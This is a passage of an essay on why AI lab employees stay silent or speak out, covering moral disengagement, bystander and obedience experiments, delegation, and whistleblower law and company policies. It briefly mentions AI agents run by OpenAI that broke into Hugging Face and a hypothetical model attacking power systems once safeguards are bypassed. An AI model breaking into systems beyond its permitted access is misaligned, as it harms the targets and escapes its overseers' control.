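| Euphemistic labelling | Uses mild words for the act | Releasing a model and fixing it afterwards is "iterative deployment" |
| Advantageous comparison | Compares the act with something worse | A rival would be more reckless |
| Displacement of responsibility | Sees the act as an authority's decision | Executives or lawmakers decide how much risk is acceptable |
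| Diffusion of responsibility | Spreads responsibility across a group | Each engineer builds only a small part of the model |
| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Ignores the harm or plays it down | Extinction is too far-fetched to think about |
| Dehumanisation | Sees the victims as less than human | Rare, though one insider spoke to Jasmine Sun of "the monkeys" |
| Attribution of blame | Blames the victims or the circumstances | The race leaves us no choice |

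Replaceability has no row of its own. It comes closest to blaming circumstances, because the person sees the harm as coming whatever they decide.

Many lab employees don't play down the consequences. Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) report in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. If such people are disengaging, they must be doing it some other way.

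Bandura thinks the first three mechanisms in the table are the most effective, because they let people feel proud of an act they would once have condemned. He says people typically justify violence by arguing that peaceful methods wouldn't work and that the violence will prevent more suffering than it causes. Supporters of the less-careful-rival argument similarly hold that restraint by one company would achieve nothing and that building AI carefully will prevent something worse. Bandura calls such calculations slippery, because the future is uncertain and people's judgments of how serious a threat is are quite biased. If he is right, employees who joined a lab to save the world have more reason to distrust their own arguments than colleagues who joined for the money.

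The change can be gradual. Bandura describes a prison guard who helped to gas 126 convicts by strapping their legs to the chair. The guard said, "I never pulled the trigger. I wasn't the executioner". At first he thought about the executions when he got home, but in the end it was "just another job".

*Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) praises Coxon as an ordinary engineer who gave up his shares to speak. Bandura would agree that good people can refuse, but not that they usually do when a large organisation has divided up the work. He points to the tobacco industry, which employed talented chemists to strengthen the effect of nicotine and creative advertisers to reach young people, though most of these employees were presumably considerate at home.

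However, the table alone doesn't show whether a justification is an excuse. A surgeon cuts people open for a good cause, calls it a "procedure", points out that the disease would be worse and relies on the hospital to decide who needs an operation. These justifications are true and are not excuses. The eight mechanisms count as disengagement only if the act violates the person's standards, and people dispute whether work on frontier AI does.

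### When someone else could raise the alarm

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané tested whether people help less when others could help instead. They put each student alone in a room to talk over an intercom with other people, whose voices were actually recordings. In one recording, a man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to choke and beg for help.

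Of the 13 students who thought nobody else could hear him, 11 (85%) reported the seizure before his voice cut out, about two minutes after it began. The share fell to 62% among students who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% (4 of 13) among those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané call this diffusion of responsibility.

The students who did nothing were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether he was all right. Students who had believed that others were listening said this hadn't affected what they did. They were almost certainly wrong, so it is hard to learn much by asking lab employees whether the size of their team affects them.

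Diffusion of responsibility is far more dangerous when several people have to act than when one person's report is enough. If five people each have a 31% chance of reporting a seizure, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. That is close to the 85% chance with a single listener, although help would come later. Suppose instead that five engineers see an alarming test result, and executives will delay the launch only if at least three of them object. If the engineers also decide independently, the chance of a delay is 97% when each has an 85% chance of objecting, but only 18% when each has a 31% chance.

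Later research suggests that the effect is real but usually smaller. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 people and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation. If half of people would help when alone, a reduction of that size means roughly 35% would help when others are present.

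The bystander effect was weaker when the emergency was dangerous or the bystanders weren't strangers. The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment by Peter Fischer in which people saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small, 50% of people who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of people who had someone else in the room. When he was large and frightening, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer and colleagues think people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly.

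In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) studied street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim in 91% of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would step in by about a tenth. On average, about 16 people were present and fewer than 4 stepped in, so most bystanders did nothing even though the victim usually got help.

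Lab employees know their colleagues and can talk to them, which should weaken the bystander effect. But an alarming test result looks much less like an emergency than a fight does. In Darley and Latané's experiment, 26 of the 65 students who answered a questionnaire said they hadn't known exactly what was happening. An engineer who sees a strange result in a training run could easily be just as unsure, and wait to see whether anyone else is worried.

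### What Milgram's subjects thought they were doing

The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied obedience at Yale University in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test, raising the voltage every time. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers carried on to the maximum of 450 volts, despite his cries. If volunteers asked who was responsible for any harm, the experimenter said he was.

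Milgram concluded that people who obey an authority stop seeing themselves as responsible for what they do, which Bandura calls displacement of responsibility. The division of labour also mattered in Milgram's experiments. When volunteers only helped with the test while someone else gave the shocks, 37 out of 40 stayed to the end. Most lab employees are in a similar position, because very few personally decide to release a model.

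Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2009, stopping after 150 volts to spare people distress. *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies* (Jarrett, 2011) reports that 70% were willing to go past this point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's original. Burger and his colleagues later analysed what people had said during the experiment. Those who expressed a sense of personal responsibility were the least likely to continue. Those who expressed concern for the victim needed more prompting but were as likely as anyone else to give the 150-volt shock.

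This finding is probably the most directly relevant to the labs, because it separates worrying about a harm from feeling responsible for it. But it is only a correlation, and people who had already decided to stop may have mentioned their responsibility to explain why.

Burger also found that people didn't respond well to orders. The experimenter had four prompts for anyone who hesitated. After "Please continue", 64% went on. After "The experiment requires that you continue", 46% did. After "It is absolutely essential that you continue", 10% did, and after "You have no other choice, you must go on", nobody did. But the experimenter always used the prompts in that sequence, so people who heard the last one had already resisted the other three.

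Haslam, Reicher and Birney, in *Nothing by mere authority*, solved this problem by giving each person only one of the prompts. They asked 100 volunteers to choose a negative word to describe each of 30 pictures of groups of people. The pictures began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family in a park, so the task became increasingly unpleasant. People who were told that the experiment required them to continue went further than those who were told "Please continue" or that they had no choice. Insulting a photograph of a family is much milder than electrocuting someone, and the prompt explained only about a tenth of the variation in who finished.

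Haslam and colleagues argue that Milgram's volunteers carried on because they believed in the science and wanted the experimenter to succeed, an explanation they call engaged followership. *Happy to have been of service* adds that many volunteers were pleased afterwards to have contributed to what they saw as a progressive enterprise. If this is right, a chief executive who talks about curing cancer or beating a reckless rival will get more cooperation from a doubtful engineer than one who gives orders will.

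Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz found much less enthusiasm for science when they listened to interviews that 91 of Milgram's volunteers gave straight after the experiment. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not...*, reports that 72% of those who had continued to the end said at least once that nobody had really been hurt. One of them told the interviewer, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me". Just under 60% of this group said they were following instructions, and fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment.

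Haslam and Reicher reply in *A truth that does not always speak its name* that these volunteers trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm, and that such trust is part of engaged followership. This makes the theory harder to disprove, since it now covers people who only trusted the experimenter as well as those who believed in the science. But this kind of trust is familiar from the labs. An engineer who thinks the executives would have cancelled the launch if the danger were real is reasoning like the man Jarrett quotes.

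Obedient people may also try to limit the harm. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes a later study in which many volunteers stressed the right answers or said them more loudly to help the learner. They were sincerely trying to protect him while still taking part in the procedure that hurt him. Some safety researchers fear that they too are trying to limit a harm while contributing to it.

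### Acting through other people

An executive who leaves a decision to a subordinate may escape some of the blame for it. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In each group of four, one person could split 20 points equally, give 9 each to themselves and a second person and 1 each to the other two, or let the second person choose between those splits. Afterwards, one of the two people who might have lost out could pay to punish the others.

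Punishment fell mainly on whoever chose the unfair split, even when the first person had delegated that choice to the second. The first person delegated much more often when punishment was possible, so avoiding blame seems to have been an important motive.

A lab employee is usually more like the second person than the first. People in this experiment blamed whoever made the final choice, so engineers may be wrong to assume that the public will blame only the executives. However, the experiment measures how people assign blame, which may not be how they ought to. Someone who delegates a decision knowing what the other person will choose is hardly less responsible for it.

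In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had some subjects repeatedly decide how much money to share with a stranger. Others hired an agent to decide for them, and could change agents if they didn't like the result. The strangers received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. The employers never had to take the money themselves, and the agents could feel they were only doing what would get them hired again.

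Employers in this experiment didn't have to ask for anything unfair. Agents who shared generously lost customers, so only the less generous ones remained. Something similar may happen at a lab whose leaders sincerely say that anyone can object to a launch but promote the people who launch on time.

People may also pass responsibility on to AI. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. Employees at companies where AI agents now do much of the work could easily be tempted to blame the agents. But people at OpenAI decided to run the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and they decided how closely to watch them.

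### Eight mice

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech, 2020) tested whether people behave worse when their own choice is unlikely to matter. The researchers offered people a small sum of money to let a mouse die. The mice were healthy, but laboratories no longer needed them, and the researchers saved those that people refused to kill. Some people decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, all eight mice died.

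Significantly more people agreed to the killing when they were in a group. This makes sense because a refusal saves fewer mice on average in a group. A person deciding alone saves one mouse by refusing. In a group of eight, all eight mice die unless everyone refuses. If each of the other seven people has an even chance of refusing, the chance that they all refuse is 1 in 128, so an eighth person's refusal saves an average of one sixteenth of a mouse. If everyone has an even chance of refusing, about half of the mice survive when people decide alone, while in groups all eight die 255 times out of 256.

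The researchers also asked people how likely they thought their choice was to matter, and these beliefs explained much of the difference. A second experiment, in which the money came at a charity's expense, produced the same pattern. The effect grew when people repeated the experiment, so experience didn't make them more scrupulous.

In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will." They compared people whose refusal of a selfish option was final with people who knew that someone else could take the option if they refused it. When there was a clear social norm against the selfish act, people did not use the excuse. When there was no such norm, they were more likely to act selfishly if someone else could do so instead.

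If this result carries over to the labs, how well "someone else would do it" works as an excuse depends a good deal on what employees think of the work itself. Few people would accept it from someone who sells poison to murderers. But there is no settled norm against training a more powerful model, and many people who do it are widely admired. Such a norm might weaken the excuse even if employees remained just as replaceable. Critics who call frontier work shameful may be trying to create that norm.

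### From an hour in a laboratory to years at a company

These experiments lasted an hour or so, and the subjects were often students. Darley and Latané thought that most of their subjects had few coherent thoughts during the seizure. Lab employees have years to think, read the arguments and discuss them with colleagues, which ought to help them notice a bad excuse.

Skill at reasoning may help AI lab employees construct better excuses. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of online lecture notes on Bandura's theory, suggests that reasoning is probably central to moral justification, displacement of responsibility and attribution of blame. If so, clever people who enjoy arguing are not especially protected from moral disengagement. Yoshua Bengio, by his own account, believed what he needed to believe despite having had a long career in which to reflect.

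The payments in these experiments were also small. Milgram paid his volunteers $4.50, and nobody can ethically run an experiment that offers people a million dollars a year to do something harmful. High pay probably makes a convenient belief more attractive, but the experiments can't show by how much.

The harm also differs. Milgram's volunteers thought they were hurting one man in the next room, and obedience fell to 40% when he was in the same room and to 30% when they had to hold his hand on a metal plate. A catastrophe caused by AI would be far away, uncertain and spread over billions of people, all of which should make it easier to ignore. But it might also kill the employee and their family, which is a reason to stop that Milgram's volunteers didn't have.

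The experiments suggest that sharing a task, trusting an authority or expecting someone else to step in can make harmful work easier at an AI lab too. Their percentages don't show how many employees this affects.

### A convenient belief can be true

An experiment can show that a belief makes people more willing to do harm, but it can't show that the belief is false. In groups of eight, most people who took the money were right that refusing wouldn't have saved the mice. The man who trusted Milgram's experimenter to stop him was also right, since nobody was receiving shocks, but he had no good way of knowing that.

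Critics don't refute an employee's claim that AI will be built anyway when they point out that it is comforting. They would need evidence about hiring, rival companies or treaties. Psychology can only help them judge how much weight to give the employee's word.

Suppose an engineer would say "my job is easy to fill" 90% of the time if it were true and, because the belief is convenient, 60% of the time if it were false. A listener who started out 50% confident that the job is easy to fill should be 60% confident after hearing this. Suppose an outside recruiter with nothing to gain would say the same thing 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Hearing it from the recruiter instead should make the listener 80% confident. The engineer's motive makes their statement weaker evidence, but it is still evidence.

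Even a true belief can be an excuse. If an engineer would have taken the job whether or not they believed someone else would fill it, that belief isn't their reason for taking it, even if it is correct. They may be doing nothing wrong, but partly by luck.

### How to tell a reason from an excuse

*AI virtues* (2020), which applies Bandura's ideas to people who work on AI, recommends prudence to spot moral disengagement. This is sensible, but even a prudent person needs something definite to check.

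A justification is more likely to be a reason than an excuse if the employee's belief in it changes with the evidence. An engineer who thinks they are replaceable could find out how long it took to fill the last five vacancies on the team, and where the new people came from. If two of the posts are still empty after nine months, the engineer should become less confident. Anyone who said that rivals would never agree to a slowdown should have become at least slightly less sure when the heads of three rivals backed Dario Amodei's call for one. If an employee drops that argument and immediately finds another for carrying on as before, probably neither argument was the reason.

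People may also avoid evidence that they are doing harm. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let students choose either $5 each for themselves and a stranger, or $6 for themselves and $1 for the stranger. About three quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the students didn't know whether taking the $6 would help or hurt the stranger, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. Close to half didn't click. Bandura gives the example of Frank Terpil, an arms dealer who supplied the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. When someone asked what his customers did with the weapons, he answered, "I don't ever want to know that." An employee who has never read their company's safety report on the model they helped train may be avoiding evidence in the same way.

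It also helps to know whether the person held the belief before it became useful to them. An engineer who argued as a student that careful companies should stay at the frontier, when no such company had offered them a job, is less likely to be rationalising. The belief has to come before they wanted the job, not just before they started it. *On the Effects of Ethical Climate(s) on Employees’ Behavior*, a study of workplace ethics, explains that moral disengagement can happen before an act as well as after it. Even an old belief may be wrong, and selective hiring can surround its holder with people who share the mistake. Conversely, an employee may have learned something on the job that justifies a change of mind.

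A fair-minded employee should accept their own argument when a rival makes it. If "someone else would do it" excuses an engineer at Anthropic, it also excuses one at xAI or at a lab in China. People often attribute their own company's haste to pressure and a competitor's to greed. The argument that a rival would be less careful needs a slightly different check, because two companies can't each be more careful than the other. Someone who relies on it could try to name two safety practices that the rival does better, and if they can't think of any, they may not have looked.

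A real reason sometimes leads to an unwelcome conclusion, so a principle that has never required an employee to do anything they would rather not do is probably working as an excuse. An employee who thinks governments should decide ought to support a strict bill even if it would lower the value of their shares. One who trusts the company because it is careful ought to want it to give up its lead over competitors when safety work needs the time.

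The same tests apply to people who have left the labs. Someone who has given up a fortune has a strong motive to believe that the sacrifice was necessary and that former colleagues who stayed are deceiving themselves. Coxon's costly resignation suggests that he is willing to accept unwelcome conclusions. But if the companies later made the changes he wanted, he would also have to be willing to acknowledge it.

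## What it costs to speak out or leave

An employee who has examined their reasons and decided they should object may still keep quiet, because they could lose their income, their career or their right to live in the country if they speak up. Outsiders can't tell that person from a colleague who sees nothing wrong.

### Why silence reveals so little

Suppose 400 of a lab's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about what it is building, but only 20 of them say so in public. That leaves 980 silent employees, of whom 380 are worried. An outsider who thought a particular employee was 40% likely to be worried should lower that estimate only to 39% after learning that the employee has kept quiet. If speaking out were easy enough that 300 of the 400 did it, silence would lower the estimate to 14%.

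The most obvious cost is money. Median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, according to self-reported figures cited in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Employees gain ownership of their shares in stages, a process called vesting, and lose any unvested shares if they leave. If a grant on that scale vests evenly over four years, an engineer who leaves after one year gives up between about $735,000 and $950,000, or more if the shares have since risen in value. Jacob Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested.

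How much an employee loses by leaving depends on where they go next. A rival lab may make up for the lost shares, but a university or a non-profit like METR usually can't. So leaving costs more for people who think no company should be doing this work than for people who distrust only their own employer.

Many lab employees are also in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. Someone on an H-1B visa who loses their job usually has 60 days to find another sponsor, and Gitau and colleagues point out that they may also lose years of progress towards permanent residency. Confidentiality agreements add the risk of a lawsuit. Because the field is small, speaking out can also damage careers and friendships. A former manager may be on the next hiring panel, and someone who calls frontier work reckless is calling many of their friends reckless.

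Some people hold back even when the stakes are much lower. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves in meetings because they feared for their reputations. Staff tell journalists some of what they don't post. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who say that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast.

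Speaking out or leaving is much harder for some employees than for others. A senior researcher who is a US citizen and has already sold a few million dollars' worth of shares can resign without hardship, but a junior colleague on a visa may not be able to. If facing hardship makes silence less blameworthy, as people normally think it does, senior staff have the weakest excuse for staying silent. The public is also most likely to believe them.

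### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that the promise had no end date and covered criticism based on publicly known facts. Signers also couldn't reveal that the agreement existed, so nobody outside could tell whether a former employee was silent because they were content or because they had signed.

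Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would handle very advanced AI responsibly, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he was risking at nearly $2 million.

The news site Vox revealed the terms in the same week that Jan Leike resigned. Within days, OpenAI apologised, promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and dropped the clause from its exit paperwork. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to vested equity. Vox then reported that his signature was on the company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel it.

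Kokotajlo couldn't have known that the company would give in, so his refusal is good evidence of how strongly he felt. The people who signed may have felt just as strongly but had less money to live on. The public record from before May 2024 is also lopsided, because former employees who had signed were free to praise OpenAI but not to criticise it.

OpenAI changed its agreements after publicity, but contract law stayed the same. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that American courts usually let adults sign away whatever rights they choose. A court might refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

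### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and William Saunders both signed it. None of the signatories who still worked at OpenAI gave their names. The letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the dangers that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. It called on AI companies to make four commitments:

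1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They would give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could also raise concerns with the public as long as they protected trade secrets.
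4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

No frontier lab appears to have adopted all four demands. OpenAI has largely met the one about non-disparagement. California now requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel, but its reports go only to people inside the company. Openness to criticism is harder to judge from outside, though Anthropic tolerated Evan Hubinger's public criticism of its preparations.

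The demand about confidential information has made the least progress, probably because it would let employees decide for themselves that the other channels have failed. A company can reasonably fear that someone will misjudge this and publish details that help attackers. But without this option, an employee whose warnings go unanswered must either give up or break a contract.

### The law in December 2026

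The United States has no general law that protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has protected workers in particular industries, such as railways and food processing, but not in AI.

Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, so the most important protection is the state's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, either to a government agency or to someone inside the company with the authority to deal with it. If a company dismisses or demotes someone within 90 days of a report, the law presumes retaliation unless the company can show otherwise. The section doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, which is the gap the Right to Warn signatories described.

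SB 53, California's main frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has done nothing illegal. But Sayidali and colleagues put the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the harm must also come about in one of a few listed ways, such as through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining engineer who discovers a danger by chance might not qualify.

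A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law they learn about at work. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to breaches of its own rules from August 2026. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* mentions a secure tool for reporting these breaches, which the EU launched in late 2025. Because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, a danger that is legal in California may be a breach in Europe. The directive also protects people who go public if official reports have led nowhere or the danger is imminent, which is close to the protection proposed in the Right to Warn letter. But it would probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer fired them.

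The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would protect employees who report any "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security to a regulator, to Congress or inside the company. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

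The bill went to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced and had not moved since as of June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons then proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so the protections were not yet law.

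Even if the federal act passes, it will leave out some of the people and concerns most relevant to AI labs. Bullock and Arnold expect that it won't protect disclosures to journalists and watchdogs, or reports of highly speculative future harms. Many lab employees most fear harms that no model has yet caused. Gitau and colleagues add that the act contains nothing about visas, leaves unclear whether unvested equity counts as lost pay, and seems to exclude evaluators who test a lab's models but work for someone else.

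The labs are divided, or at least inconsistent, about laws that protect whistleblowers. Anthropic supported SB 53, but The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections because the protections could expose trade secrets. The concern is legitimate, since an employee could hand valuable code to a competitor and call it whistleblowing. That is a reason to limit who may receive a report, but it doesn't justify letting a company punish someone who goes to a regulator in confidence.

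### A danger that breaks no rule

Suppose an engineer at a Californian lab finds that its new model can attack power companies' computers by itself once a user gets round the safeguards. She thinks this could cause $50 million in damage. The company adds some safeguards that she believes are easy to bypass and decides to release the model. The company has not lied, and its published safety framework allows the release. This is a variation on a case Bullock and Arnold describe.

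She can tell her manager, but section 1102.5 won't protect her because nobody has broken a law, and SB 53 won't because the damage is far below $1 billion. She would be relying on the company's promise not to retaliate. If she tells California's attorney general instead, those laws still won't protect her, and the company might also be able to sue her for disclosing technical details. Federal law lets people disclose trade secrets to officials in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Judges sometimes protect employees whose dismissal offends public policy, though LawAI warns that this is hard to predict.

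Her position is stronger if the danger is larger or the company breaks its own rules. SB 53 penalises large developers that don't follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that such a developer has ignored its framework is reporting a violation of law. The table shows which protection would apply to her in each case.

| Whom she tells | $50 million danger, no rule broken | $2 billion danger, no rule broken | Company ignores its own framework |
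|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Company policy only | SB 53, if her job covers such risks | Section 1102.5 |
| The attorney general | Nothing clear | SB 53, if her job covers such risks | Section 1102.5 |
| A journalist | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Illinois and New York protect employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so an engineer might be safer in her company's New York office than in a state without such a law.

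The federal bill would help her in California too, but perhaps less than it seems to. It covers a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a danger, and her company would argue that its new safeguards were an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete those words for this reason. Her best first step is to see her own lawyer before she tells anyone else, since she can do that in confidence.

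An employee in her position can't fairly be called a coward for hesitating. But the law is a weaker excuse for silence than it appears, because it doesn't stop her from telling her manager. If she won't do even that because no statute protects her, she is treating a small risk to herself as more important than a large risk to other people.

### What the companies promise

Where the law doesn't protect them, employees depend on their company's internal policy on raising concerns. OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish one in October 2024, a few months after the exit agreements became public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders and campaigns for stronger protections, assesses the version that replaced it in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, helped write several of the analyses cited above.

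OpenAI's policy grew from 3 pages to 13. It now treats AI safety concerns as a separate category, with examples such as unsafe outputs and breaches of the company's preparedness framework. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two working days and to give an update within 30. AIWI calls it the most comprehensive policy at any frontier lab, but found no route for appeals, no clear statement that employees could enforce the promise against retaliation in court, and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. It also found no commitment to the monthly updates that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

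Anthropic has published a narrower policy about breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no policy by January 2026. One company, which Koch declined to name, sent a cease-and-desist letter in response to AIWI's campaign for publication.

AIWI warns insiders that people who report internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers try internal channels first, so this figure doesn't show that those channels are riskier than going outside. If 90% of whistleblowers report internally first, they will make up 90% of the retaliation cases even when both routes are equally risky.

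### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the attack on Hugging Face, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, which Koch (2026) wrote with Amber Scorah and Google DeepMind's Alex Turner. Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI had signed the White House accord on working with outside evaluators.

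The researchers denied the accusation in an open letter a week later, saying they didn't believe they had dealt with anyone "outside the mandates of our jobs". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes. Balesni said the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI replied that there had been a "significant breach of trust" and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

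Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the three shared. Either way, a researcher whose job includes talking to evaluators now knows that three people lost their jobs in a dispute over such conversations, and may not know what the company allows. The three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that used to be normal. If OpenAI was justified, it could reduce that fear by telling staff exactly which rule the researchers broke.

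Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about why OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Hardly anyone can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation, and colleagues deciding whether to object can judge only by the timing.

### What insiders told the AI Whistleblower Initiative

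AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its publication campaign, reports interviews with current and former insiders at frontier labs. A large share of them didn't know about or understand their company's internal reporting system, and some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing or might even be a trap. One said it felt uncomfortable to ask about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said managers automatically learned which employees had taken part in whistleblower training.

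AIWI doesn't give the number of interviews, and people with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity, so its findings show that some insiders distrust their reporting channels but not how many do. The fear of subtle consequences is still plausible, and the law deals badly with such consequences, because an employee can sue over a dismissal much more easily than over dull assignments or a missed promotion.

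AIWI has collected 22 whistleblower cases, 16 of them anonymous, from seven AI and technology companies. Some of the whistleblowers kept their jobs, and some of the disclosures led to safer products or new policies. AIWI publishes the cases partly to encourage other insiders, so they may have turned out better than whistleblower cases usually do.

A survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University could provide better figures. It invited employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to say anonymously what concerns they were aware of and what stopped people from raising them. AIWI promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results as of early December 2026. Employees chose whether to take part, so worried staff may be over-represented, though those most afraid of their employer may not trust an anonymous link enough to respond.

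## Which beliefs go with whistleblowing and exit

What employees stand to lose by speaking out can't fully explain who does it, because colleagues with similar jobs and shares make different choices. Their beliefs may explain some of the difference. Most of the evidence comes from other workplaces, such as government offices, hospitals and accounting firms, where researchers have studied for decades why some people report wrongdoing and others keep quiet.

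### Intending to report and reporting

Much of this research asks people what they would do, which may be a poor guide to what they actually do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples covering 18,781 people. Personal characteristics, the workplace and the type of wrongdoing were all more strongly linked to intending to blow the whistle than to doing it. According to *On the Appropriatness of Research Design* (Bjørkelo and Bye), only two of the studies Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran found had measured both intentions and actions, and these suggested that the two were unrelated.

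The 2005 meta-analysis also suggested that the threat of retaliation makes people less willing to report in a hypothetical case but isn't linked to whether they report in a real one. People probably still care about their jobs when the risk is real. Bjørkelo and Bye point to timing as an explanation, because studies of real workplaces ask people about their fears after they have reported or kept quiet. In one American survey from the early 1980s, employees who had taken a complaint outside their organisation were the most likely to expect retaliation, and some of them had presumably already suffered it.

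An invented example shows how this could hide the effect of fear. Suppose 100 employees fear retaliation and 100 don't, and 30 of the fearful employees and 60 of the others report a problem. If managers then treat the reporters so badly that 27 of the 60 become fearful, 57 of the 127 fearful employees in a later survey will have reported a problem, along with 33 of the 73 others. Both shares are about 45%, so fear will seem to make no difference even though it halved reporting.

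*Intention without action* (Oelrich, 2021) compared whistleblowing intentions with real decisions in a single survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. The same factors influenced both, but people who faced only an imaginary decision underestimated how much retaliation and their company's rules and training would affect a real one. Engineers who say they would report a dangerous test result even if they lost their jobs for it are probably sincere, but they may be less likely to do it than they think.

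### Fairness, loyalty and concern for the public

People deciding whether to report a colleague often have to choose between fairness to everyone and loyalty to their group. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (2013), Waytz, Dungan and Young asked 83 people online how likely they would be to report a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative for offences ranging from taking $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who put fairness above loyalty were more willing to report. The correlation was 0.28, so this preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness.

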